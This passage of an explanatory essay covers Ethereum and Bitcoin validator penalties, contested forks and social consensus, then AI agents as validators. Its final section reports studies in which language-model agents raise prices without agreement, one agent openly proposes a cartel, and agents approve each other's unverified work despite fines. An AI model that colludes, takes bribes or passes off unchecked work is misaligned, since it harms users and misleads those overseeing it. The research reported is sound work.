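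Clients also depend on code that their developers didn't write. Sigma Prime's *update 43* reports five security advisories for networking libraries that Lighthouse uses. Patching them took three mandatory releases in four weeks. Smith (2026), in *Ethereum Gossipsub Bug Reveals Security Risks Beyond Consensus*, describes another networking bug, found with the help of AI, that an attacker could have used to crash nodes remotely. A single outsider with such a bug could take many validators offline without bribing any of them.

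*MetaMask Starts Ethereum Validator Exits After Staking Incident* (Jones, 2026) reports that in October the wallet company MetaMask began withdrawing thousands of validators after their rewards went to an unexpected address. Without that explanation, it might have looked as if someone had bribed the validators to leave.

### The correlation penalty

The second slashing penalty grows with the amount of stake slashed at about the same time. eth2book gives the formula:

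penalty = min(*B*, 3*SB*/*T*)

*B* is the validator's deposit, *T* is the total stake, and *S* is the stake slashed from 18 days before the validator's own slashing to 18 days after it. For a deposit of 32 ether:

| Stake slashed together | Share of deposit lost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.96 ether (about $2,000) |
| 33% | 99% | 31.68 ether (about $65,000) |
| One third or more | 100% | 32 ether |

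The old code rounded this penalty down to a whole number of ether, so a validator slashed along with 1% of the total stake would have paid nothing. Under the current rules in Ethereum's *beacon chain* specification, it pays 0.96 ether. A validator that returns early from an invalid chain can't count on a light penalty, because slashings over the next 18 days increase the penalty.

The penalty rises with the share of stake involved because a single contradictory vote threatens nobody, while simultaneous contradictory votes from validators holding a third of the stake may be an attempt to finalize two histories. A multiplier of three takes the whole deposit once that share reaches one third, when such an attack becomes possible.

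The objection is that the formula punishes shared errors as if they were collusion. Suppose a bug in a popular client makes 33% of validators sign contradictory votes. An operator who chose that client because thousands of others had tested it would lose 99% of its deposit, while one who wrote careless software and ran it alone would lose almost nothing. But if the protocol excused bugs, attackers would have a strong incentive to disguise attacks as bugs. The penalty also gives operators a reason to avoid the most popular client, provided they know which one it is and consider a disaster that has never happened on the main network.

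The mass slashing of September 10, 2025 was far too small for the formula to matter. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) traces it to the staking company Ankr, which used SSV's system for dividing each validator's key among several operators. During maintenance, Ankr accidentally ran a second copy of 39 validators outside that system with the same keys. If each validator had 32 ether, its second penalty would be about 0.003 ether, or $7. Some reports counted 40 validators, probably because they included another one on SSV that had been slashed about an hour and a half earlier. SSV Labs treats that slashing as a separate incident.

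### Extending the penalty to missed votes

A validator pays the same penalty for each missed vote whether it goes offline alone or along with 30% of the network. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* (Buterin, 2024) proposes charging more when many validators miss votes together. A large operator's mistakes tend to affect all its validators, even if it has registered them under unconnected names, so the protocol could charge large operators more without identifying them.

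dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7716*, turned this into a formal proposal, which they have since revised. Let *x* be the share of stake that is offline beyond its recent average. The protocol would multiply the main penalty for a missed vote by

min(256, 1 + 765*x*).

The multiplier is about 9 when an extra 1% of stake is offline, 78 at 10%, and 256 at one third, where finality fails. A validator that went offline for a day along with 10% of the stake would lose about 0.07 ether, or $145, including lost rewards, instead of about $7. In a replay of the Prysm outage, affected validators lost 45 times as much as they did under the existing rules. An earlier draft would have raised their losses by only 1%.

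The money would be destroyed, as in slashing. If online validators received it instead, they could profit by knocking their competitors offline.

A reply in *Analysis on ''Correlated Attestation Penalties''* argues that correlated penalties could backfire during a chain split. When the Nethermind client failed in 2024, its users could stay offline until they knew more or switch clients at once. Switching risked helping to finalize an invalid chain if Nethermind turned out to be right. Waiting is usually safer for the network, but a higher penalty for being offline pushes users to switch, perhaps to the most popular client.

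The revised proposal addresses part of this problem by applying the multiplier only to validators that produce no timely vote at all, so a correct minority that keeps voting pays no extra penalty. The multiplier is highest at the start of an outage and falls as other validators return, so a slow recovery adds less to the total penalty. But an operator who switches off as a precaution still pays the higher rate.

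A validator that is offline for an unrelated reason is penalized too. If 40% of the stake is down, six hours offline would cost that validator about three weeks of rewards. dapplion and colleagues call this unavoidable, because the protocol can't identify which validators belong to the failing group.

### Telling a bug from a coalition

People investigating a failure can look for evidence that the protocol doesn't have:

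| Question | Suggests a common bug | Suggests a coalition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who failed? | Users of one client or host, with many different owners | A few owners, using several clients | Validators don't have to disclose their clients or owners |
| What did they do? | Failed at every task | Left out certain payments or blocks and did the rest normally | A coalition can also go completely silent |
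| Who gained? | Nobody obvious | The members, or someone who paid them | Payment may take place off the ledger |
| When did it end? | Soon after a fix | When the members had what they wanted | A coalition can wait for a fix and return with everyone else |

The Prysm outage fits the first pattern well. Participation fell by roughly Prysm's share, the affected validators lost money, and they came back after the developers announced the workaround. But *Post Fusaka issues summary* also records late blocks and many short competing branches, which could also have come from an attempt to remove recent blocks.

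The most convincing evidence of a software fault comes from reproducing the failure with the same software version and the same messages. Even that doesn't prove the failure was innocent, because someone could have sent the messages on purpose. After the 2023 outages, Offchain Labs acknowledged that old votes could be used to overwhelm Prysm nodes. Investigators therefore also have to find out who sent the messages. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues, 2025) showed that observers can link validators to particular machines. That can help investigators find validators that share a host, but it can also help an attacker choose targets.

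The only evidence available to the protocol is the signed messages that reach the chain. It could require validators to declare which client they run, but members of a coalition could lie. It also cannot wait for an investigation before responding to a loss of finality. Slashing leaves more time, since the second penalty comes 18 days after the first. Ankr found its mistake in less than three hours, but no finding would have changed the penalty.

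## Hard forks and social consensus as the last resort

Social consensus is the agreement among users, developers and exchanges on which chain and which rules they recognize. Miners and validators can build whatever chain they like, but they can't make anyone accept its coins as payment. People can run different software to cancel a penalty that the code imposed for an accident, or to impose one that the code could not.

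### How users overrule miners and validators

A hard fork changes the rules such that old software rejects the new blocks, so everyone who wants to follow the new chain has to upgrade. It can change anything, including who owns which coins. A soft fork only tightens the rules, so old software still accepts the new blocks. If most miners enforce the tighter rules, their branch is the heaviest and the chain does not split.

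In a user-activated soft fork, nodes start enforcing a tighter rule on a set date without waiting for the miners. They reject any block that breaks the rule, however much work went into the chain. Other nodes accept both kinds of block and follow the heavier branch. If the stricter branch ever pulls ahead, they switch to it, and payments made only on the branch they left disappear. The stricter nodes never switch to the other branch, so the threat to that branch is serious, but only if the stricter one might attract most of the hashpower.

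No rule says how many people must agree to a fork. In practice, several groups have to make compatible choices:

| Group | What it decides | Why the others care |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Which rules go into the clients | Most operators install the standard release |
| Exchanges | Which chain's coin keeps the old name | Most people buy and sell there |
| Issuers of dollar-backed tokens | On which chain they will pay out dollars | A dollar in the bank can back only one of two copied tokens |
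| Miners or validators | Which chain to extend | A chain without them stalls |
| Coin holders | Which coin to keep | Their trades set the price |

### Deleting stake and scrapping machines

Suppose Ethereum has 100 validators with one unit of stake each, and 60 of them refuse to build on any block that contains Alice's payment. The other 40 can install software that ignores the coalition's blocks. On their chain, the 60 appear to be absent, so the inactivity leak drains their deposits. The coalition's stake must shrink from 60 units to 20 before the honest 40 hold two thirds of the total, which takes about four weeks under the current formula. Coalition members who voted on both chains to save their deposits would sign contradictory votes and could be slashed. A hard fork could also delete the 60 deposits at once.

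The coalition keeps its full deposits on the old chain, so the severity of the punishment depends on which coin people want. If 95% of the value moves to the new chain, a $66,000 deposit on the old one is worth $3,300. If only half moves, it is worth $33,000.

Bitcoin miners have no deposits to delete, but users can change the hash function, a step Budish and colleagues call a "nuclear option". Monero's developers made a similar change in April 2018 to shut out specialized chips, and the network's hashpower fell by more than half.

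### Why a returning node needs a checkpoint

Users of a proof-of-stake blockchain rely on social consensus even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose Alice's node has been offline for two years, and validators who have since withdrawn their deposits sign a rival history that starts when they held 67 of 100 votes. Nodes that stayed online reject it, but Alice's node receives two histories, each with valid signatures.

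Alice can solve this by getting the fingerprint of a recent finalized block from someone she trusts, such as a friend or her client's developers, and rejecting any chain that doesn't contain that block. Buterin named this dependence "weak subjectivity" in 2014. Ethereum's calculation, which is deliberately cautious, lets a node stay offline for about two weeks before it needs a new checkpoint. Alice can compare several sources, so this requires little trust, but she can't learn from signatures alone which ledger other people are using.

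A returning Bitcoin node can compare the work behind each chain instead. It still needs rules for deciding which chains are valid, and people have repeatedly disagreed about those rules.

### The DAO, 2016

The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. By the end of May 2016, it held about 14% of all ether. On June 17, someone used a bug to withdraw the same balance repeatedly and took 3.6 million ether, worth about $50 million. The contract's rules locked the money for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to respond.

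Developers first proposed a soft fork in which miners would refuse any transaction that moved the money. They dropped it after researchers found that an attacker could flood miners with transactions that took long calculations to check and paid no fee when rejected. Instead, a hard fork on July 20 moved the fund's ether to a contract that repaid investors. In an earlier online poll weighted by holdings, 87% of the vote had supported the hard fork, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether.

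Most miners and users followed the fork. A minority objected to rewriting a ledger they considered final and continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still held the stolen coins. The exchange Poloniex was trading Ethereum Classic's coin within days.

No miner had broken the protocol, and nodes had correctly accepted the thief's transactions as valid, so the fork overrode Ethereum's rules instead of enforcing them. The size of the loss seems to have mattered more than principle. When a wallet bug in 2017 locked about half a percent of all ether, the owners of that ether asked for a similar rescue and never got one.

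### The campaign for SegWit, 2017

Segregated Witness, or SegWit, was a soft fork that would let Bitcoin process more payments. It would activate only if miners signalled support in 95% of blocks, so miners with just over 5% of the hashpower could veto it. In spring 2017, miners signalled support in only about a third of blocks.

A pseudonymous developer, Shaolinfry, proposed that users' nodes reject every block that did not signal for SegWit from August 1. In May, more than 50 companies and mining pools with over 80% of the hashpower agreed as a compromise to activate SegWit and later double the block size through a hard fork. In July, miners adopted a lower threshold and began rejecting non-signalling blocks themselves, nine days before the users' deadline. SegWit took effect on August 24. By then, some of its opponents had left to start Bitcoin Cash.

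Supporters of the campaign say the users' threat made the miners give in, while others credit the companies' deal. The deadline probably hurried the miners, but nobody can tell whether they would have given in without the deal. The events of November are better evidence of users' power, because the companies abandoned the larger blocks for lack of support even though the original signatories had included pools with most of the hashpower.

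### Steem and Hive, 2020

On Steem, a blockchain for social media, coin holders elected 20 main validators, known as witnesses. Each holder could vote for up to 30 candidates, and their full stake counted toward each one, so whoever controlled the largest block of votes could choose all 20.

In February 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, bought Steemit, the company behind Steem's main website. Steemit owned about a fifth of all Steem coins, and its founders had promised not to vote with them. Steem's witnesses feared that Sun would break this promise, so they used a soft fork to freeze the coins.

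On March 2, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex staked their customers' coins and used them to vote for Sun's candidates, who replaced all 20 witnesses and lifted the freeze. Binance and Huobi soon withdrew their votes and said they had misunderstood the purpose, but the coins they had staked still took 13 weeks to unlock.

On March 20, Steem's former witnesses and their supporters launched Hive, a copy of the ledger that left out Steemit's holdings. They also gave no coins to accounts that had backed Sun's witnesses, though some of the owners may have backed them in good faith. In May, Steem's new witnesses retaliated with a fork of their own, which confiscated 23.6 million coins from 64 accounts, including some belonging to prominent supporters of Hive.

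### Bitcoin's dispute over stored data, 2025–2026

In October 2025, Bitcoin's main client relaxed its default limit on arbitrary data in the transactions it relays. Opponents responded with BIP-110, a one-year soft fork to restrict images, text and other data. Its limits include a 34-byte cap on most new transaction outputs, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *BIP-110 Signaling Monitor*.

Bitcoin's BIP-110 required support from 55% of blocks. If it fell short, nodes running it would, starting at block 961,632, reject every block that did not signal support. The network reached that block on August 8, 2026. According to Monitor's *Napad na Bitcoin hitro propadel* (2026), miners with 2.53% of the hashpower supported the change, and their chain produced two blocks in eight hours, while the main chain produced almost 50.

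The new chain, which had stricter rules, inherited a mining difficulty set for the entire network's hashpower. Dashjr estimates in *Draft BIP* that only 0.15% of that hashpower remained, so the next difficulty adjustment would have taken about 25 years. The new chain had no prospect of overtaking the main one, so ordinary nodes faced no risk of switching to it.

When a developer proposed closing BIP-110, Tonoski (2026), in *BIP 110*, objected that an estimated 18,000 nodes still accepted its rules and that the coins on them were real bitcoins. Another developer, Mark Erhardt, replied that the main chain had grown by 134 blocks and that the only miner building on the latest BIP-110 block had quit. Nodes are cheap to run, so the node count doesn't indicate how many people would buy the coin.

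As a last resort, the losing side then switched its chain, from block 961,640, to a hash function that Bitcoin's specialized chips can't compute. It also made the starting puzzle about four million times easier. The first new block had to contain a newspaper headline from August 30, to show that nobody had mined it earlier. Dashjr maintains that this chain is Bitcoin and that the miners had left it. The change let the chain run without the old miners but did little to punish them, because they could still use their machines on the main chain.

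Splits can also cost bystanders money. Without a safeguard called replay protection, a payment signed for one chain is valid on the other. If Alice sells her coins on the small chain, the buyer can copy the transaction to the main chain and take her bitcoins too. Faridi (2026), in *BIP-110 Revival Push Brings Chain-Split And Replay Risks Back Into Focus*, warned of this danger before the restart.

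### Why outside enforcement makes punishment credible

Validators who control the ledger can keep evidence against themselves out of it, but they can't stop other people from valuing a different ledger. Chung and Liu-Zhang distinguish algorithmic slashing from "social" slashing, which relies on an authority outside the protocol, and suggest that social slashing may be the only effective response to their scheme.

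Even a small chance of social slashing can deter a validator from joining when the gain is small. In their scheme, a validator with a $66,000 deposit joins for a gain of $1 because the deposit is never at risk. If there is one chance in 10,000 that users make the deposit worthless, the expected loss is $6.60, and joining is no longer profitable. For a gain of $20,000, the chance would have to be above 30%. The deposit therefore deters validators again, but only in proportion to the likelihood that users will act.

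Social slashing also targets individuals, unlike a fall in the coin's price. A validator that expects 80 others to attack can't prevent the price from falling, but it can save its own deposit on the new chain by refusing to join them.

People can also use evidence that code can't assess, such as months of missing payments, leaked messages or a company's public statements. In August 2022, after the sanctions on Tornado Cash, Buterin supported burning the stake of validators who censored transactions on a government's orders. Coinbase's chief executive said the company would stop staking rather than censor if it had to choose. He was answering a hypothetical question, so his statement is only weak evidence that such threats work.

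Gans and Halaburda conclude from their model of majority attacks that blockchains must rely on social forces outside the protocol. But users can only punish attacks they notice, and they could miss the small, repeated attacks in that model.

### What it takes to carry out the threat

Organizing a fork takes time. The DAO fork came 33 days after the theft, and Hive launched 18 days after the takeover of Steem. Such delays matter less for punishing Ethereum validators, because the protocol limits how fast they can withdraw their stake. Under the rule in force since 2025, at most about 57,600 ether can leave each day, so a coalition with two thirds of all stake would need more than a year to withdraw it. But a fork can't recover dollars that attackers have tricked an exchange into paying out.

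Someone also has to write the new software, test it and persuade others to run it. Grimmelmann and Windawi point out that a blockchain's protocol and software are public goods, so everyone would rather others did the work. Holders have little reason to help, because they own coins on both chains after a split and can wait to see which wins. Those who move early may end up on a chain that nobody uses, as Tonoski did.

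A few companies can decide the outcome of a contested fork. When Ethereum switched from miners to validators in 2022, some miners kept a copy of the old chain running. Circle and Tether, the largest issuers of dollar-backed tokens, had already said they would support only the new chain. On the old chain, every loan backed by their tokens lost its collateral. Buterin warned that year that such issuers could end up deciding contested forks. Someone who wanted to protect an attacker from punishment might need to bribe or threaten only those issuers and a few exchanges.

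A community can also take money from people who have done nothing wrong. Deleting the stake of an exchange or a service such as Lido would mostly hurt depositors who never signed a block. Bitcoin's next big rule change may raise the same problem even though there is no attacker to punish. A powerful quantum computer could forge the signatures that protect existing coins. Crypto Briefing's *Bitcoin Core developers prioritize post-quantum signature proposals by January* (2026) reports that on December 3 nine senior developers made replacing these signatures their top priority.

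Owners would have to move their coins to the new system, but some have died, lost their keys or stopped paying attention. Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of Arbitrum, thinks coordinating the move could be the main obstacle, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin’s Post-Quantum Shift May Depend on Dormant-Coin Coordination, Goldfeder Says* (2026). Freezing unmoved coins would protect them from thieves, but would also confiscate them from any owner who came back too late.

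### Buterin's warning

In *Don't overload Ethereum's consensus* (May 2023), Buterin warned developers not to count on a fork to rescue their projects. His main concern was restaking, in which validators pledge the same deposit as security for both Ethereum and another service. He had no fundamental objection if validators who cheated that service only lost their deposits. He saw danger in a service that relied on Ethereum's users to fork the chain if a majority of the service's validators cheated.

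Suppose such a service reports the price of ether in dollars and most of its validators lie. To punish them, Ethereum's users would have to agree on the true price, even though the blockchain itself was working correctly. With enough such services, users would have to judge many disputes unrelated to Ethereum, and any of them could split the chain.

Delphi Digital, a research firm, agreed but argued that any application could become too big to fail. Its example was Lido's token, stETH, which then represented about 31% of staked ether and 5.5% of all ether. If a bug let someone create stETH from nothing, would Ethereum fork? It had forked to rescue the DAO, which held 14% of all ether, but not to recover the half percent lost in 2017. If Lido has kept the share of stake it had in June 2026, stETH now represents about 7.5% of all ether. Its holders may reasonably expect a rescue, which gives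 them less reason to worry about Lido's risks.

In 2024, the restaking service EigenLayer introduced a separate token, EIGEN, as a practical alternative to forking Ethereum. Holders can fork EIGEN if validators commit a fault that people can recognize but code can't. This confines the dispute to people who chose to take part, but they still have to agree on who is guilty.

### The punishment problem among people

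Alice lost money by fining Dan even when the fine worked. Joining a successful fork costs much less, because once people expect others to adopt a chain, adopting it is in their own interest. As Grimmelmann and Windawi note, anyone who rejects the ledger everyone else accepts is left with coins nobody will trade for. The temptation to free-ride therefore mainly affects those who would have to organize the fork or move first. Developers, foundations and large holders sometimes have enough at stake to do this work, which is how the DAO's investors got their money back.

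Social consensus is still subject to the problem of who guards the guardians, because nobody stands above it to correct its mistakes. People join the side they expect to win, whether or not it is right, so a rumour or an exchange's announcement can matter more than the evidence. A minority can leave with its own copy of the ledger, as the supporters of Ethereum Classic and Hive did, but it then has to find people willing to buy its coins.

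## AI agents as validators, bribers and colluders

A validator runs client software that follows fixed rules, but its owner chooses the client and decides whether to alter it for money. An AI agent, a program built on a language model that can plan and use tools, could take over those decisions. It could read a bribe offer, compare the payment with the risk and change the client's settings without involving a person. A person would still choose the agent and set its aims.

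Agents can also trade on a blockchain, bidding for positions in blocks as MEV bots do, or make deals that smart contracts enforce. An agent that runs validators can sell its votes, while a trading agent has no votes of its own but can buy them from others. An agent that only makes deals relies on validators to carry them out.

### Finding and accepting bribes

For an operator who values their time at $30 an hour, one minute spent reading an offer costs 50 cents, which is 25 times the two-cent bribe for a vote against a recent Ethereum block. The scanning programs that Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect would avoid this cost. A language model could also interpret offers written in plain English, negotiate the price and check a contract's code for traps. Nobody seems to have measured how much cheaper this would make bribery.

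AI agents would probably notice bribe offers that human operators miss, which would weaken a protection against bribery. They could also make refusal more consistent, since an owner of 1,000 validators could give one instruction to reject every bribe.

Bribing a few validators can be enough to delay a block on a small network. *Competition, Collusion, and Corruption* (2026) tested an attack on Bullshark, a protocol in which validators publish blocks at the same time and each block refers to earlier ones. One attacker among 13 validators tried to hold back a victim's block by not referring to it. Alone, it succeeded 38% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance. When it bribed three honest validators to do the same, it succeeded 66% of the time, more than the 58% that four attackers achieved together. Ignoring a block makes a validator's own block less well connected, and the bribed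 validators took on that disadvantage for the attacker. The protocol allows validators to ignore blocks in this way. The test involved no language models and assumed that the validators would accept the bribes.

### Raising prices without an agreement

The best evidence that agents collude comes from pricing games. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 sell competing products over many rounds. Each agent saw its own sales and profit but did not know how demand worked and could not send messages.

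| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents told to maximize long-run profit | 22% |
| One long-run agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One large and one small language model | 21% |
| Three long-run agents | 36% |
| Four long-run agents | 11% |
| Five long-run agents | 3% |

Three builders produce most Ethereum blocks, the same number at which prices rose most. But builders bid in auctions, and Titan sees valuable transactions that its rivals don't, so their situation is closer to the case of unequal data. This kind of truce also doesn't require language models, as the slow-bidding bots of 2019 showed.

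*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a similar game between two copies of a small DeepSeek model. The product cost $1, the competitive price was $1.47, and the perfectly collusive price was $1.93. The agents charged $1.67 on average and captured 44% of the extra profit available from collusion. When another agent could fine them, they still charged $1.64. Telling them not to collude raised the price to $1.90 but lowered their profits, so they seem to have priced badly rather than colluded better. The more capable GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better.

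Agents sometimes openly propose a cartel. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had suggested common prices to rival agents in a vending business test.

### Approving work without checking it

Validators approve one another's work. Cahyono (2026) studied a similar game in *Sticky Collusion*. Two agents each checked a piece of code for bugs, then voted on whether to accept the other's result. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log. Logs were at least 2,000 characters long, but messages could hold only 200, so an honest agent had to reject every time. However, the game awarded 10 points for each correct verdict, and accepting usually earned the most points.

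New agents started by rejecting. Cahyono waited until a pair had twice accepted each other's unverified work, saved their history, and then replayed it under different conditions. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that rewards had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
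| 10-point fine, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point fine and a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fine is a poor stand-in for slashing because it only cancelled the reward for a correct verdict. An agent that accepted good work ended up with nothing, just as if it had rejected it. When one colluding agent was replaced and rewards stopped, the newcomer refused to collude, but its partner still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. The newcomer often learned to do the same when rewards continued. Expelling one guilty validator may therefore achieve little if its accomplices stay and the bribe is still available.

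Making the rule possible to follow worked best. Once complete logs fitted into the messages, colluding agents accepted deliberately faulty work in only two of 135 cases. This suggests they had settled on a shortcut around an impossible rule, which is different from taking money to approve work they knew was wrong. The game did not include a briber or a blockchain.

### When copies think alike

The assumption that validators decide independently is even weaker if many of them consult the same model. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open-ended questions, such as naming a city. Some participants were rewarded for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and others for giving a different one. When rewarded for matching, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When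 rewarded for differing, copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

The chance that two copies give the same answer is the sum of the squares of each answer's share. A 72% match rate therefore means that, on average, between 72% and 85% of copies choose the most popular answer. Among people, the range is 31% to 56%. If these answers were votes, enough copies would agree to pass Ethereum's two-thirds quota without communicating.

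If validators run copies of one AI model, rival sign-up contracts might fail to split a censorship cartel, because the copies might all pick the same contract. But they might just as well all follow the protocol, which is the most obvious choice. In the bribery models, everyone staying honest and everyone taking bribes can both be equilibria, and a network of copies seems more likely than a mixed one to end up at either extreme. The danger resembles that of validators running the same client software, except that the shared fault would be in the AI model's judgement rather than in the client's code.

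Copies of the same model could also frustrate attempts to spread risk. If 1,000 owners each told the model to pick an unusual client, many might get the same one. Ballestero and colleagues found that models' answers varied more when they first wrote a long list of answers and then chose one at random. An ordinary random number generator would make that choice more reliably.

### Fines, identities and informers

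In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) look for AI versions of the measures governments use against cartels. A fine becomes a deduction from the agent's reward. Barring a company from public contracts becomes cutting an agent off from tools, memory or other agents. Leniency becomes immunity for the first agent to report the others. In human markets, such immunity saved the truck maker MAN a fine of about €1.2 billion after it revealed a European cartel.

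In one cited experiment with simple learning programs, collusion fell almost to zero as the fine grew. The language-model experiments used small fines (a few percent of profits in the pricing game), so they don't show that large fines would fail to deter collusion.

Idowu and colleagues see several obstacles. It is hard to tell which part of a model or its training led to collusion, or whether the agent meant to collude. A developer can relaunch a banned agent after changing 1% of it. Agents may learn to avoid detection, and harsh penalties could discourage useful cooperation.

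A blockchain deposit avoids some of these problems. Slashing takes the deposit tied to a validator's key whether a person or an AI agent chose the vote, and a relaunched agent needs a new deposit. But the penalty can fall on the wrong party. If a flaw in one popular model led 1,000 owners' validators to sign contradictory votes, the owners would lose their deposits while the model's developer would lose nothing.

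*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking agents to a legally responsible person or company, as number plates link cars to drivers. The link could stay private until a court needed it. This would give victims someone to sue and make it harder for one owner to pose as many different owners. It would also require identity checks on Ethereum's validators, which Ethereum was designed to avoid.

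*Breaking the Secret* describes a scheme for anonymous informers in which every robot pays a deposit to join, and an informer pays a second deposit that it forfeits if its report is false. Cryptographic signatures show that a report came from a member of the group without revealing which one. Running the contract costs about $0.30, and in tests the group performed about as well as one with no collusion. The design assumes that the system's manager is honest and that nobody can change how the contract works. That may be reasonable for robots that use somebody else's blockchain, but not for validators who would have to report one another on the blockchain they run.

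### Binding agents to their promises

Agents that can't trust each other may still cooperate if code enforces their agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models in a board game. Two copies of a model each had to cross a board of red and blue squares while holding chips of mostly one colour, so they often had to promise to spend chips on each other's moves. On average, players failed to keep 32% of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku-4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

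In another version, the players negotiated a contract before the game, a separate model turned it into code, and the game carried it out automatically. On boards where neither could finish alone, both players finished 79% of the time with a coded contract and 61% without one. When the contract stayed in plain language and a model interpreted it at each move, both finished only 46% of the time, partly because they made fewer additional trades. Binding promises would help a cartel as much as an honest partnership. The game's software always enforced the coded terms, so the experiment did not test enforcers who take bribes.

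Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, go further and try to make breaking an agreement impossible. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa:

1. Both sides sign a contract written in a formal language. The agent may spend at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate.
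2. The agent runs inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The agent can act on the outside world only through the Airlock.
3. With each action it requests, the agent has to supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract, whatever happens next.
4. The Airlock checks the proof. If it is wrong, nothing happens and the agent can try again.
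5. Once the agent proves that the hotels are booked and the visa granted, the Airlock pays the agency. If the deadline passes first, it refunds the family.

The guarantee holds even for a malicious agent, because the Airlock never relies on the agent's intentions. It also doesn't need anyone to punish breaches, which avoids the problem of each enforcer leaving that job to others. This is hard to reconcile with the view that reliable enforcement needs many enforcers, since a single gatekeeper does all the enforcing.

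The paper proposes that a third party trusted by both sides operate the Airlock. It also says anyone may host one, because each side can use remote attestation, a signed report from the computer's hardware, to check which software is running. Both sides then have to trust the hardware and its maker, as well as the proof checker, the Airlock's code and its descriptions of the outside world. Attestation also can't stop a host from switching the machine off.

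An Airlock that held a validator's only key could refuse to sign contradictory votes. It could also refuse to vote against the heaviest chain, which would block the two-cent bribe that slashing can't punish. But a host who controlled its connection could hide blocks from it. Owners who hoped to sell their votes would have no reason to install it. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far worked out the design for one agent under one contract, not for a network of validators.

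### Copying on Bittensor

Bittensor is a blockchain that pays for AI work. In each of its separate markets, called subnets, suppliers called miners perform tasks such as answering prompts, and validators score the quality of the results. The blockchain combines the scores, giving more weight to validators with more stake, and pays validators more when their scores are close to the consensus.

Suppose validators with 40, 35 and 25 units of stake give a supplier scores of 3, 5 and 6. The stake-weighted median is 5. A validator who waits for these scores and submits a 5 matches the consensus without testing anything. This is second-order free riding, because the copier leaves the work of enforcement to others. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a paper from the network's developer, reported that some validators were doing this and earning at least as much as honest ones. Bittensor's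 *The Weight Copying Problem*, a guide updated in August 2026, states that many large copiers used the median to out-earn every honest validator.

To deter copying, Bittensor encrypts scores temporarily so that copiers see only old ones. If outdated scores cost a copier $10 whenever the suppliers' quality has changed, and it changes in half of all rounds, copying loses $5 a round on average. Honest testing is then more profitable if it costs less than $5 a round. If quality rarely changes, old scores remain accurate and copying is still profitable. Bittensor concedes that nothing can prevent copying in that case, although another setting can remove copiers.

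Punishing copiers directly would be risky. Opentensor points out that an honest validator with a slow connection can look like a copier, and that two validators' scores can each look like a delayed copy of the other's.

Encryption also doesn't stop validators from sharing their scores privately before submitting them. Opentensor suggested using hidden test items with known answers to catch such groups, but left this to future work. Collusion would need few participants. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined 121,567 wallets across 64 subnets up to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and in more than half of subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority. Suppliers' rewards depended much more on their stake than on their performance scores.

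Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, and their data end just before a major change to Bittensor's rules. The network has since grown to 128 subnets, according to Gaspar's *State of Bittensor*. Lui and Sun's figures show an opportunity for collusion but no actual case of it, while Bittensor itself admits the copying. People chose to run the copying software, so this is evidence about incentives, not about how AI agents respond to them.

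### An experiment worth running

Language models have already voted on what goes into a blockchain. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes BlockAgents, a system in which agents debate a proposed answer and record it if a majority approves. The paper addresses malicious agents but not bribed ones. There seems to be no published experiment in which language models control validators and are offered bribes.

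A useful experiment could run many private copies of Ethereum with 100 validators each, and give every validator an AI agent that can change its client's settings. The experimenters would offer a few cents for a vote against a new block, which carries no penalty, and $40,000 in play money for signing two conflicting blocks, which puts a $66,000 deposit at risk. Some agents would have instructions to follow the protocol, some to maximize profit, and some only to keep the validator running. Some networks would use a single AI model and others a mixture. For comparison, other networks would replace the agents with human operators or a simple program that takes every profitable bribe.

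The main result would be how often the bribed votes reached 54 in 100, enough to remove a recent block when combined with two proposer slots in a row, or 34 in 100, enough to finalize conflicting blocks. If agents took bribes only when told to maximize profit, the owners' aims would matter more than the use of AI. If agents in single-model networks tended to accept or refuse together while those in mixed networks split, a shared model would be a common point of failure. Each network would count as one observation, because 100 copies of a model are not independent subjects. The experimenters should also withdraw the bribes partway through to see whether the agents return to honest voting.
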